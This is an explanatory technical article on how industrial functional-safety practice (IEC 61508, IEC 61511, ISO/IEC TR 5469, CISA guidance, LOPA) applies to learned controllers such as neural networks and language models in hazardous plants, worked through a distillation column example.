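# What verification of industrial control systems can teach about learned controllers in hazardous plants

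## How plants are controlled and protected, and where learned controllers act

Industrial control systems are the sensors, computers and valves that run chemical plants, refineries, power stations and waterworks. Hazardous plants usually have separate equipment for control and safety. The basic control system holds temperatures, pressures and flows near the values needed to make good product. The safety system, which rarely has to act, brings the plant to a safe state when the process leaves its permitted range. Engineers have decades of practice in specifying, separating and checking safety systems, using methods that range from reliability calculations to mathematical proofs about short programs.

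A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, not from rules that an engineer wrote. It may be a neural network, a policy from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or a language model. The term "artificial intelligence" is too broad to distinguish these controllers from conventional ones. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies, classes even conventional control logic and some safety systems as a form of AI that does not use machine learning, and by that definition most plants have used AI for a long time. Whether a controller is learned matters for verification because an engineer can read a written rule and check it against a requirement, but cannot do the same with a few million trained parameters.

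How far the established practice covers a learned controller depends on what the controller writes, how often, and what equipment stands between it and the hazard.

### One control loop, from sensor to valve

A hypothetical distillation column separates a flammable solvent mixture. A reboiler at the bottom, which is a heat exchanger fed with steam, boils the liquid. The vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser at the top, which cools it back to liquid. Part of that liquid flows back down the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. The column normally runs at 5 bar. If the reboiler makes vapour faster than the condenser can condense it, the pressure rises, and with enough steam it will exceed what the vessel can hold.

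A temperature loop governs the boiling. A sensor on one of the lower trays measures the temperature, and a transmitter sends the reading to a controller as an electrical signal. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, the target value that the loop tries to hold, and calls the difference the error, *e*. Most plant controllers then compute their output *u* with some version of the proportional-integral rule:

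*u*(*t*) = *K* · [ *e*(*t*) + (1/*T*) · ∫ *e* d*t* ]

Here *K* is the gain and *T* is the integral time, both of which an engineer tunes for each loop. The first term depends on the present error. The integral keeps growing while any error remains, so the loop settles only when the temperature reaches its setpoint.

On this column, the output *u* becomes the setpoint of a second, faster loop, which measures the steam flow and moves the steam valve until the flow matches. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. An outside program could act on the boiling by changing the temperature setpoint, the steam-flow setpoint or the valve position. A program that writes the temperature setpoint acts through two conventional controllers, but one that writes the valve position bypasses both.

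### The scan cycle and the languages of control logic

Many loops and most interlocks run on a programmable logic controller (PLC). (An interlock is a rule that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds; a trip is an interlock that shuts equipment down.) *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving properties of PLC programs, describes the scan cycle that a PLC repeats for as long as it runs. The PLC first copies all its input readings into memory, which gives it one consistent snapshot of the plant. It then executes the program from top to bottom, using only that snapshot and values stored in earlier cycles. Next it copies the results to the output modules, which drive valves and motors. Finally, it handles network traffic, runs diagnostics, and resets a watchdog timer that confirms a healthy scan. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

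The cycle limits reaction time. Suppose a scan lasts 50 milliseconds and the column's pressure crosses its limit just after the input step. The program works from the old reading until the next cycle begins and changes the output only at the end of that cycle, so the delay is nearly 100 milliseconds. This is negligible for a column, since a large valve needs seconds to close. The cycle also gives the program a simple mathematical form. As Dantas and colleagues point out, inputs stay constant while the program runs, so each scan applies one fixed function to the inputs and the stored values, and an automatic checker can reason about repeated applications of that function.

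The languages for these programs come from IEC 61131-3, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its current edition, from IEC (2025), specifies one textual language, structured text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram, together with sequential function charts for organising a program into steps. Older accounts list a fifth, Instruction List, which Dantas and colleagues mark as deprecated. Structured text resembles the teaching language Pascal. The column's high-pressure trip takes two lines of it:

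```
Trip := (Pressure > 7.0) OR (Trip AND NOT Reset);
SteamValveOpen := NOT Trip;
```

When the pressure rises above 7 bar, `Trip` becomes true and the steam valve closes. After the pressure falls, the second half of the first line keeps `Trip` true by reusing its stored value from the previous scan until an operator presses the reset button. Pressing the button while the pressure is still above 7 bar has no effect, because the first half of the line keeps `Trip` true.

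A ladder diagram shows the same logic in a form derived from relay wiring. Each line, or rung, has contacts, which represent conditions, and ends in a coil, which represents the result. The first rung would end in the `Trip` coil. Its contact for high pressure would be in parallel with a branch of two contacts in series, one for `Trip` and one for "not `Reset`". A second rung would lead from "not `Trip`" to the valve. Electricians can follow such a drawing without software training, which helps explain why ladder diagrams are so widely used. Dantas and colleagues put them at over 60% of the installed base in North American and Japanese manufacturing.

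### Which standard covers what

IEC 61131-3 defines how to write a PLC program but does not cover whether the program is safe. A companion part, IEC 61131-6 (IEC, 2012), sets requirements for the hardware and built-in software of safety PLCs, which are controllers that serve as the logic part of a safety system.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in every industry, from railway signalling to medical machines. In its introduction to the standard, IEC (2005) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a heat sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

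The same introduction distinguishes two requirements. A hazard analysis determines the safety function, which is what has to happen, and a risk assessment determines the safety integrity, which is how certain it has to be that it will happen. IEC's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function might be to stop the blade within one second once the cover lifts by more than 5 millimetres. The required integrity depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether someone lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. For the column, "close the steam valve when the pressure exceeds 7 bar" is an incomplete safety function because it has no time limit, and it doesn't specify the required integrity.

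IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power. According to IEC (2017), a manufacturer that develops a new safety device follows IEC 61508. A company that designs, integrates or operates a safety system built from suitable devices follows IEC 61511, provided that it programs them in a restricted language of the kind that PLCs offer. Anyone who writes the embedded software inside a device, or who uses a general-purpose programming language, follows the software part of IEC 61508. A neural network in a safety system would normally involve embedded software or a general-purpose language, so its developers could not rely on IEC 61511 alone.

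Both standards are fairly old. In February 2026, the IEC was still selling the 2016 edition of the first part of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment (IEC catalogue, 2026). The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC project record, 2026), and the revised scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

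### Random failures and systematic faults

Safety engineers sort failures by cause because the cause determines which remedies work. A random hardware failure is physical, as when a seal ages, a circuit burns out or a valve stem corrodes. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of similar parts is fairly stable, so they can use it in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or the documentation can remove. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and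 incomplete or wrong sensor readings.

Such a fault can be as small as a misplaced pair of brackets in the two-line trip. If the programmer had written the first line as `(Pressure > 7.0 OR Trip) AND NOT Reset`, the program would still pass an ordinary test in which the tester raises the pressure, sees the valve close, lowers the pressure, presses reset and sees the valve open. But an operator who held the reset button at 9 bar would open the steam valve, and a button that jammed in the pressed position would disable the trip permanently. Duplicate hardware protects well against random failures but very weakly against a fault that every copy shares. Installing a second PLC with the same program would not help here, since both would open the valve in the same scan.

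Training errors, like software errors, are systematic and do not come from wear. If a network's training data contained no case of lost cooling water, its response to that event was still fixed when training ended, and every copy of the network will respond the same way. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to automation engineers, lists "indirect implementation of specification" among the typical challenges of trained models. A requirement for the trip corresponds to a line of code, whereas engineers translate a requirement for a network into a choice of data and a training objective, and an algorithm then tunes the parameters. The resulting network has, at best, a tendency to meet the requirement.

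Engineers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the same input can produce different answers. A bad answer is still a systematic failure in the standards' sense, even though it may look random, because no part has aged and the remedy is retraining or redesign, not a spare part.

Conventional safety software was never fully testable either. IEC acknowledged in its 2005 introduction that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. The standards therefore require more rigour in specifying, writing and checking software as the potential consequences of failure become more serious. This approach works best on small programs, so engineers keep trip logic small.

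### Layers of protection and safety integrity levels

No plant relies on one barrier. Rausand describes a layer of protection as an independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation, and his examples fall roughly into the order in which a growing disturbance would meet them. On the column the layers are these:

| Pressure | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Around 5 bar | Basic control system | The loops adjust steam, reflux and cooling |
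| 6 bar | Alarm | An operator follows a written response, such as cutting the steam by hand |
| 7 bar | Safety system | The high-pressure trip closes the steam supply to the reboiler |
| 8 bar | Relief valve | A spring-loaded valve opens and vents vapour to a flare |

Further measures, such as deluge systems, fire walls and evacuation, limit the damage once containment has failed. The relief valve contains no software. Pressure lifts it whatever has gone wrong in the computers, although a valve that is too small or blocked will still fail.

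The safety system in the table includes every device from the sensor to the final element, as IEC defines it, and not only the PLC. Myklebust and colleagues draw the same arrangement for a pressure vessel, with pressure measurement, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve. The column's trip follows this pattern, with its own pressure transmitters, safety PLC and steam-line shutoff valve, which is separate from the control valve that the flow loop moves.

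According to Rausand, a protection layer should address one particular hazardous event, share no common cause of failure with the other layers, be dependable, and be auditable. The first property limits what each layer can do about a learned controller's mistakes. The high-pressure trip, for example, protects only against high pressure. If the controller floods the column with liquid, or runs the reboiler dry at 5 bar, the trip will not act, and protection has to come from other interlocks, which someone must have specified in advance.

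A safety function's safety integrity level, or SIL, specifies how reliable it has to be. Each of the four levels is defined by a probability of failure on demand for functions that respond to rare events, up to about one a year, and by a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. The first two columns of figures below come from Rausand, and the last is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand.

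| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The two scales, dangerous failures per hour and failures per demand, roughly agree when there is about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴, so a SIL 2 function that fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times an hour fails about once in 114 years. A SIL 2 trip that faces one demand a year and fails on one in a hundred fails about once in 100 years.

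The level applies to a whole safety function, though it is often mistaken for a property of a device. A vendor may sell a PLC as suitable for SIL 3, but a sticking shutoff valve can still reduce the trip to SIL 1. Engineers calculate the number behind the level from hardware failure rates, so it does not cover systematic faults, although people often assume it covers every kind of failure. For systematic faults, the standards prescribe methods of work that are stricter at higher levels, and the claim that a program is good enough for SIL 2 rests on evidence that people followed those methods. A trained network has no table of component failure rates, and most of the prescribed methods assume that someone wrote the program.

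### Three kinds of learned controller

Neural networks have been used in process optimisation since the 1990s, and CISA includes machine learning among techniques that critical-infrastructure engineers have used "for many years". Most of that use is advisory or predictive, such as estimating when a pump will need repair. Learned controllers that write to the process are less common, and they differ too much for one verification method to suit them all.

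| Learned controller | What it writes | How often | What remains between it and the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sets valves | Valve positions | Every second to every minute | Nothing in the basic control system |
| Network that imitates a model-predictive controller | Usually setpoints, sometimes valve positions | Every few seconds to every few minutes | Usually the conventional loops |
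| Language model | Setpoints or recovery steps | Every few minutes | The conventional loops, and often an operator |

A network that sets valves directly replaces the proportional-integral controllers. It reads a few dozen measurements and returns valve positions, and it is typically trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. Such a policy has run a column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. The network can be small, and its calculation is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so a modern controller can run it fast enough. CISA reports that some PLCs already run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies. Small size also makes mathematical analysis of the network conceivable.

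Imitation of a model-predictive controller starts from an established technique. A model-predictive controller holds a mathematical model of the process, and at every step it looks for the sequence of moves *u*₀, *u*₁, … that minimises a cost such as

Σ [ (*y*ₖ − *r*)² + *λ*(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)² ]

where *y*ₖ is the predicted measurement *k* steps ahead, *r* the target and *λ* a penalty on abrupt moves. The search also has to respect limits, for instance that the predicted pressure stays below 5.5 bar at every step. The controller carries out only the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem afresh. On a large unit the solving can be slow. Engineers can therefore record many thousands of situations along with the optimiser's first move in each, and train a network to reproduce the moves. The network answers almost at once. In exchange, the pressure limit has changed its status: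 in the optimiser it was an explicit constraint, and in the network it survives only as a pattern in the examples. Clipping the output can restore a limit on the moves themselves. It cannot restore a limit on future pressure, which depends on how the column responds.

A language model acts more slowly and less directly on the valves. It can read alarm lists, trends, operating procedures and notes from the last shift, and use them to propose a new setpoint or a sequence of steps to recover from an upset. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) divides the uses of such models in control engineering into indirect uses, which support research, and direct uses, which help with designing and operating controllers. It presents both as extending human capability, not replacing it. Letting a model write setpoints to a running plant is an extreme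 case of direct use.

Letting a language model write setpoints also departs from how language models are usually deployed in plants. Plant engineers arrange their networks in levels, with sensors and valves at level 0, PLCs at level 1 and business systems at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. CISA favours designs that push data out of the plant network and give the AI system no lasting access back in. A language model that writes setpoints from a business network needs that access, and one installed inside the plant network adds a large, opaque piece of software to it.

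How much authority the model has does not depend on what it writes. Myklebust and colleagues borrow a three-level scale from the European aviation safety agency, in which the AI assists a human, collaborates with one, or operates autonomously. The same language model with the same prompt is an assistant if an operator enters each setpoint by hand and an autonomous controller if the setpoints are applied automatically.

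### A bad setpoint on the column

On the example column, the learned controller writes two setpoints every five minutes, one for tray temperature and one for reflux flow. It could be either an imitating network or a language model. It reads the plant's measurements but cannot write to the safety PLC.

Suppose that on a hot afternoon the condenser is already near its capacity, and the controller raises the temperature setpoint from 120 to 128 degrees to purify the bottom product. Each component below the controller then works as designed. The temperature loop responds to the 8-degree error by raising the steam flow setpoint, the flow loop opens the control valve, and the reboiler boils harder. The condenser cannot keep up, so the pressure rises past 6 bar and an alarm sounds in the control room. If the operator is too busy to respond, the pressure reaches 7 bar, the safety PLC sets `Trip`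 to true, and the shutoff valve closes. If that valve sticks, the relief valve opens at 8 bar.

All of this can happen within the five minutes before the learned controller next writes anything. The conventional loops carried out the mistaken setpoint accurately because a loop has no information about whether its setpoint is sensible. Putting the learned controller above the loops keeps it from moving a valve abruptly and slows the consequences enough for an operator or a trip to act. But the alarm, the trip and the relief valve kept the column safe in this episode, and that depended on their working independently of the learned controller.

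## What standards and regulators allow a learned component to do

In the episode on the column, the learned controller chose setpoints and, by design, had no part in the trip. Standards are much stricter for a network that decides when to close the steam valve than for one whose mistakes the valve protects against, so an engineer has to decide the learned component's role before choosing how to verify it.

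### Roles and classes in TR 5469

The main international document on the subject is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers three uses of AI: performing a safety function, controlling equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and helping engineers design a safety function, for example by drafting the code of a trip with a language model. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

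A technical report contains guidance, not requirements, so nobody can claim formal compliance with it. It may still matter in a dispute. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) notes that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done, whether or not they are binding.

The report divides the three uses into six usage levels. The right-hand column below applies each one to the distillation column.

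| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automated decisions | A network decides when to close the steam shutoff valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs that a pressure transmitter is drifting |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip logic |
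| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | A language model drafts the transmitter diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller writes the temperature setpoint |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network estimates product purity from exported data |

A second scale grades the technology by how well existing methods can deal with it. In class I, developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. In class III, no known methods would reduce the risk far enough. One product can contain components of several classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the software libraries that execute a neural network may well be class I,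 while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

The two scales together determine what a developer has to do. Class I components follow existing standards at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, developers add further verification and validation. The report gives no guidance for class III at those levels. At level D, the ordinary standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot influence the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the component may keep learning after it goes into service.

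### Where the column controller falls

The column controller belongs at level C. The report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which is how often the system has to act. The controller cannot write to the safety PLC, but it can affect the trip through the steam and the pressure, a path that no network firewall blocks.

Suppose the pressure reached the 7 bar trip point once every ten years when operators chose the setpoints, and reaches it once a year under the learned controller. If the trip fails on one demand in a hundred, it used to fail to stop the pressure rise once every 1,000 years and now fails once every 100 years, even though the trip and its SIL have not changed.

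An engineer could try to move the controller to level D by restricting its setpoints so tightly that it cannot raise the demand rate. The report lists "behaviour control", along with segregation, as a condition for that level. But according to the same report, a learned component within such tight limits can end up doing little more than following the limiter, which makes it pointless to install.

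The class depends on the kind of controller. A small network that imitates a model-predictive controller could plausibly be class II, since mathematical methods exist for checking networks of that size. It might reach class I if engineers could analyse its parameters after training and turn their findings into ordinary, validated engineering knowledge. A language model has billions of parameters that nobody can review in this way, so it seems to belong in class III. On a strict reading, a language model that writes setpoints to a running column therefore has no recognised route at level C. The report doesn't prohibit such a controller, but a plant that installed one could not cite the report to support that choice unless it first made a convincing case for level D.

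### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

A neural network inside the safety system itself would normally come under part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. The 2010 edition has tables that grade techniques for each SIL, and Table A.2, on software architecture, includes artificial intelligence. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

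In the standard, "not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique anyway should explain why in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement. These requirements are demanding, but a developer can in principle meet them, so this row does not ban the technique.

The row also covers less than it appears to. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and its description in part 7 of the standard concerns software that forecasts or corrects faults and supports maintenance and supervision. The description assumes that developers can derive the rules from the specification and check them against it. That assumption suits the expert systems of earlier decades, which reasoned from written rules, much better than a trained network. Ladkin similarly observes that standard techniques can mostly handle AI built on explicit logic, but that IEC 61508 has no means of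 dealing with software whose inner workings resist analysis.

The famous row hardly addresses a neural network that decides when to trip a column, but this helps the developer little because all the other tables still apply. An annex to TR 5469 goes through them one by one. Many techniques carry over, including black-box testing, configuration management and impact analysis after a change. Most of the difficulties are in the trained model. Coding standards work for the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. Some formal verification is possible, though hardly for a whole AI system. Tracing system safety requirements forward into software requirements becomes hard when nobody can write the requirement out in full. For example, a rule to detect every pedestrian has to cover a person in a wheelchair and many other cases that its author may not think of.

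That last difficulty would arise for a network meant to recognise "dangerous operation" in general, but not for the column's trip, because its requirement is a single pressure limit.

These tables do not apply to the column controller as long as it stays in the basic control system and the plant's risk calculations take at most limited credit for basic control.

### The revision in progress

If the published text follows the draft, the third edition of IEC 61508 will add an explicit rule on trained models, which the standard now lacks. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's posting of the draft of part 1, adopts the classes of TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes". The draft standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of a companion document,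 ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows a SIL for the hardware that runs such software. A SIL 3 computer could therefore run a class III model that has no SIL, so buyers reading a data sheet should distinguish the hardware's SIL from the software's.

The draft of part 3 is less clear, because its scope, as posted by BSI, names classes II and III after class I without stating whether or how the software requirements apply to them. IEC's list of main changes in the final version of part 3 does not mention AI. It mentions an annex on "data driven systems", but the 2010 edition uses that term for software that engineers configure with tables of data, not for machine learning.

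After the November vote, IEC's project record still listed the third edition as in development, so the 2010 edition remains in force.

The companion document, TS 22440, may take longer. It is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report, it sets requirements. Part 1 covers the same three uses as TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, the abstract from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a document to use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026, and committee drafts often change substantially. If the third edition comes out in early 2027, as the 61508 Association expects, it could refer developers of class II software to requirements that are still in draft.

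Process plants that follow IEC 61511 face a further delay, because the new edition of IEC 61508 will not automatically give them a route for learned safety functions. IEC 61508 is a basic publication, and its requirements bind a sector standard such as IEC 61511 only where the sector's committee refers to them or includes them.

### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is written for plant owners, not equipment developers, and is the most direct of these documents on language models. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false answers. OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any legal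 duty.

"Almost certainly" allows for a few exceptions, and "safety decisions" is open to wider interpretation. A language model that decides when to trip the column is plainly making a safety decision. A language model that raises the temperature setpoint from 120 to 128 degrees is making a production decision, but on a hot afternoon that change brings the column to its trip within minutes. An owner who reads "safety decisions" narrowly would let the model make the change. Judging the decision by its consequences would rule it out, and is closer to the reasoning behind usage level C.

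For control that isn't a safety decision, CISA advises owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". One reason it gives is that when AI influences control directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI actively updates control logic, it also advises owners to use safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of plant state to set the points at which a person intervenes.

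On the column, the simplest intervention point is to have an operator approve every pair of setpoints. At one pair every five minutes, the operator would make 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift. Few people would examine the ninetieth as carefully as the first, and CISA warns that reliance on AI erodes operators' skills and awareness. Requiring approval only past a threshold makes better use of the operator. For example, the controller might apply small changes on its own but wait for approval before moving the temperature setpoint by more than 2 degrees, or before raising it at all when the pressure is above 5.5 bar.

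TR 5469 expresses more doubt about human supervision. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An operator who overrides a learned controller may make the same mistake. Human approval therefore reduces one risk and adds another, and neither document estimates how the two compare.

CISA is firmer about returning to control without AI. It says every process that AI takes part in should have a failsafe mechanism to "revert to traditional automation or manual", and owners should set thresholds in advance at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. Owners should also add the AI's new failure states to existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Reverting is fairly easy on the column because the conventional loops are still running and need only a safe setpoint from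 another source. A network that sets valves directly replaces those loops, so the owner would have to keep them tuned and ready to take over.

### European law and British nuclear regulation

Standards become binding mostly through law and contracts, and European law is moving towards independent assessment of learned safety components. From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This wording may not cover a network whose training ended before delivery, since such a network no longer evolves.

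A distillation column is pressure equipment, not machinery, so its trip comes under the Pressure Equipment Directive, which classes devices that shut equipment down at a pressure limit as safety accessories. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, builds on both machinery and pressure equipment law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. On that wording, a setpoint controller supplied as part of the equipment might qualify, even though TR 5469 would place it outside the safety function. A separate high-risk category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list chemical plants. In November 2025 the European Commission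 proposed changes to the high-risk rules, including later starting dates, so anyone relying on them needs to check the latest version of the Act.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals rather than listing permitted technologies. The operator of a nuclear site has to show in a safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under its assessment principles for computer-based safety systems, ONR looks for evidence that the developers followed suitable standards throughout, and for an examination of the finished system by people independent of the developers. A trained network could enter a nuclear safety system by this route, but its developers would struggle to show that they had followed suitable standards because, as under IEC 61508, most of the established methods assume that a person wrote the program.

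### Whether safety functions should contain learned parts

The argument for allowing learned components starts with hazards that written rules cannot detect. A camera can show a person entering a danger zone or vapour leaking from a flange, but nobody has managed to write reliable rules for recognising either from pixels. Refusing an imperfect detector can lead to deaths if there is no other detector to use. ISO/IEC values AI in safety functions for its potential to reduce risk in new ways, and expects complex automated systems to need more advanced safety concepts than the present ones. The Analog Devices engineer thinks the benefits may become so great that the guidance against AI has to change.

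This argument is weak for the column's pressure trip. A transmitter measures the pressure directly and one comparison settles whether it is too high, so a network could only make the trip harder to verify. The argument is stronger for a learned component that adds to the conventional trip and cannot weaken it. Suppose a network detects early signs of flooding and can close the steam valve but never hold it open. If it misses an event, the plant is no worse off than before, provided that nobody has reduced the other protection because of it. If it raises a false alarm, the plant loses production and goes through an unnecessary shutdown, which carries some risk. TR 5469 allows for this arrangement at level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

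Ladkin argues that TR 5469 misdescribes learned controllers. In the passage he quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and produces something like a prediction. The algorithm is conventional software with no safety role. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control. After an airliner lost all its control surfaces in 1989, NASA flew a similar aircraft in which a neural network translated the pilot's ordinary commands into changes of engine thrust. The network sent commands to the engines rather than answering queries, and a wrong command could have directly caused a crash. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

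Part of this objection no longer applies, because the passage Ladkin quotes does not match the published report. The report distinguishes a model from the parameters that training gives it, and notes that the parameters often contain the safety-relevant knowledge. That description fits a neural controller. The report also discusses control explicitly, explaining, for instance, that a fixed limit on a controller's output is usually the wrong protection for a system that responds with a delay.

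But his point about the controller's role in safety still holds under the new wording. TR 5469 sorts AI by whether it is inside or outside a safety function. This works well for a column, where closing the steam valve leads to a safe state whatever the controller was doing. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its controller has to keep working. Some chemical processes are more like the aircraft. A reactor that generates its own heat may need correct cooling for hours after the feed stops, and a controller that regulates this cooling continuously performs a safety function, even if the drawings label it basic control.

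## Sizing and separating the protective interlocks

Closing the steam valve makes the column safe, so the owner can protect the column against high pressure without first proving that the learned controller is good. Engineers use how often the pressure will reach the trip point to work out how reliable the trip that closes the valve has to be. They then separate the trip from the controller so that a single fault cannot disable both.

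### Hazard study and layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers start by listing what can go wrong, which in process plants they usually do in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes it as a workshop for experts in the design, operation and maintenance of the equipment. The team goes through the plant section by section and combines words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For example, "more flow" of steam to the reboiler raises the pressure and, if nothing intervenes, ruptures the column.

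With a learned controller, the team has to add the controller's outputs to the possible causes. The team normally judges causes by what operators and loops have done before, but that experience is a poor guide to an optimiser, which may choose combinations of setpoints that no operator has tried. It is safer to consider every value the controller can write, however unlikely it seems, including values that arrive late, freeze or oscillate. Enforcing fixed setpoint limits in the basic control system makes this study much shorter.

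IEC (2003), the first edition of part 1 of IEC 61511, requires the hazard assessment to cover start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running. It also requires a record of the assumed demand rates. Installing a learned controller changes one of those assumptions, so the owner has to revisit the assessment even if the trip itself is unchanged.

A HAZOP finds the dangerous scenarios but does not settle how reliable the protection must be. Part 3 of the standard, IEC (2016), illustrates several methods for that step, including a qualitative one called a risk graph. Many companies use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. Each LOPA scenario has one initiating event, one consequence and a set of protection layers between them. The expected frequency of the consequence is

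*f* = *D* · *P*₁ · *P*₂ · …

where *D* is the number of initiating events a year and each *P* is one layer's probability of failure on demand. Engineers compare *f* with the frequency that the company is prepared to tolerate, and any gap shows how much more protection the plant needs.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands. Multiplying gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands, but if both layers depend on the same sensor and most of their failures come from it, the true figure is close to one in 100.

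### What IEC 61511 lets an owner claim for basic control

IEC 61511 leaves most of the numbers in a LOPA to the company, but it limits how much credit the basic control system can have. Clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition treats the control system as a possible cause of hazardous events and states that its dangerous failure rate "shall not be assumed to be better than 10⁻⁵ per hour" unless the system conforms to the standard. That is 0.088 failures a year, or about one every eleven years. The 2016 edition keeps the clause and the number but refers to the average frequency of dangerous failures as an initiating source. Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the US committee that works on the standard, reads out the new wording in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, and says that most operating companies round the yearly figure to 0.1.

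A second clause limits how much risk reduction the owner can claim for the basic control system when it serves as protection. On the column, for example, that system might cut the steam automatically at 6 bar. The 2003 edition (clause 9.4.2) requires the risk reduction factor for this protective layer to be below 10, while the 2016 edition (clause 9.3.2) also allows exactly 10. The owner therefore has to assume that the layer fails at least one time in ten.

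The 2016 edition also limits how many protection layers in the same control system can be counted for one scenario. According to Kenexis, clause 9.3.4 allows two layers in the basic control system when something else, such as a failed pump, starts the scenario, but only one when the control system starts it. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support this rule. Two layers that share only a processor can reduce risk by a factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000 because of the shared processor. A standby processor does not help, because it takes over only if the first one detects its own failure.

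A learned controller that writes setpoints acts through the basic control system, so it makes sense to treat its mistakes as failures of that system. The owner of the column can then count either the 6-bar alarm or the automatic steam cutback as a protection layer, but not both. The owner cannot count even that one if it uses the pressure transmitter whose wrong reading caused the controller's mistake.

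### Whether a learned controller deserves 0.1 a year

An owner may not assume fewer than 0.1 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary controller, and a particular controller may be much worse. Kenexis considers this figure very pessimistic for conventional loops, since it implies that a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. The committee kept it for two reasons. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the boundary of SIL 1 for functions that act continuously, so anyone who claims a better rate is claiming to have a safety controller and should design it as one. People also change ordinary loops without formal review, for instance by leaving one in manual. Neither reason is evidence of how often a trained network writes a dangerous setpoint.

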